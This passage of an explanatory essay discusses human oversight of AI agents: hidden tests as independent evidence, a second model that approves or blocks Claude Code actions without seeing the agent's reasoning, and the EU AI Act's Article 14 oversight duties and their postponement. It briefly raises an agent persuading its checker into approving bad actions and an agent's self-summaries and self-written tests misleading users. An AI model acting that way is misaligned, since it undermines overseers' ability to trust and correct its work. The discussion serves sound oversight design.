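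The knowledge that only the user has is mostly unwritten. A user may know that a customer will accept a late delivery but not a change in price, or that a folder with a dull name contains a colleague's only copy of her thesis. The user also knows what result they want, which their request may express badly. This knowledge can justify a confident override, but the user has to realise that it is relevant before the agent deletes the folder. The agent can also often get it by asking.

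After several hours, a coding agent may have read hundreds of files and made dozens of choices that its user never saw. The user's main evidence about that work may be the agent's own summary, which is no more independent than the autopilot's position alarm on the Royal Majesty. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code have a similar weakness, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

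A user can create independent evidence by keeping some tests from the agent. Suppose a programmer writes 20 tests for a new function, shows the agent 15 and runs the other five afterwards. The agent can't tailor its work to the hidden five, so a failure is good evidence that something is wrong. The hidden tests are operator-only information, but withholding them harms the agent's work less than withholding the hazard data in the 1,000 missions, provided that the agent still gets a full description of what the function should do, because it then has everything it needs to write the function. If the hidden tests contain a requirement that appears nowhere else, the agent will fail them even if it did everything the description asked for.

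Withholding the agent's reasons from whoever checks its actions can also help. Anthropic has added a second model to Claude Code that can approve or block actions in place of the user. That model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. The second model may still miss the same problems as the first, especially if both had similar training.

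### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness and run parts of the electricity supply. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

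These rules deal with authority and, to some extent, expertise, but they do not require the overseer to have any evidence that the system lacks. A clerk who sees only a credit score may be allowed to reject it without having any way to tell when they should.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias also has limited support from experiments. Explaining the errors to the students in Skitka's experiment reduced only commission errors, and just putting a warning in the manual would probably achieve even less.

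For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because two people who don't see each other's answers cannot leave the work to each other as easily as Skitka's pairs could, though a poor photograph could still mislead both.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, 2 August 2028.

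Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the settings in which researchers have studied override. The Act excludes military systems such as Patriot, and aircraft remain under aviation law. An ordinary coding agent is high-risk only if someone uses it for a purpose on the Act's list, so the developer will mostly decide whether users can check an action before it takes effect.
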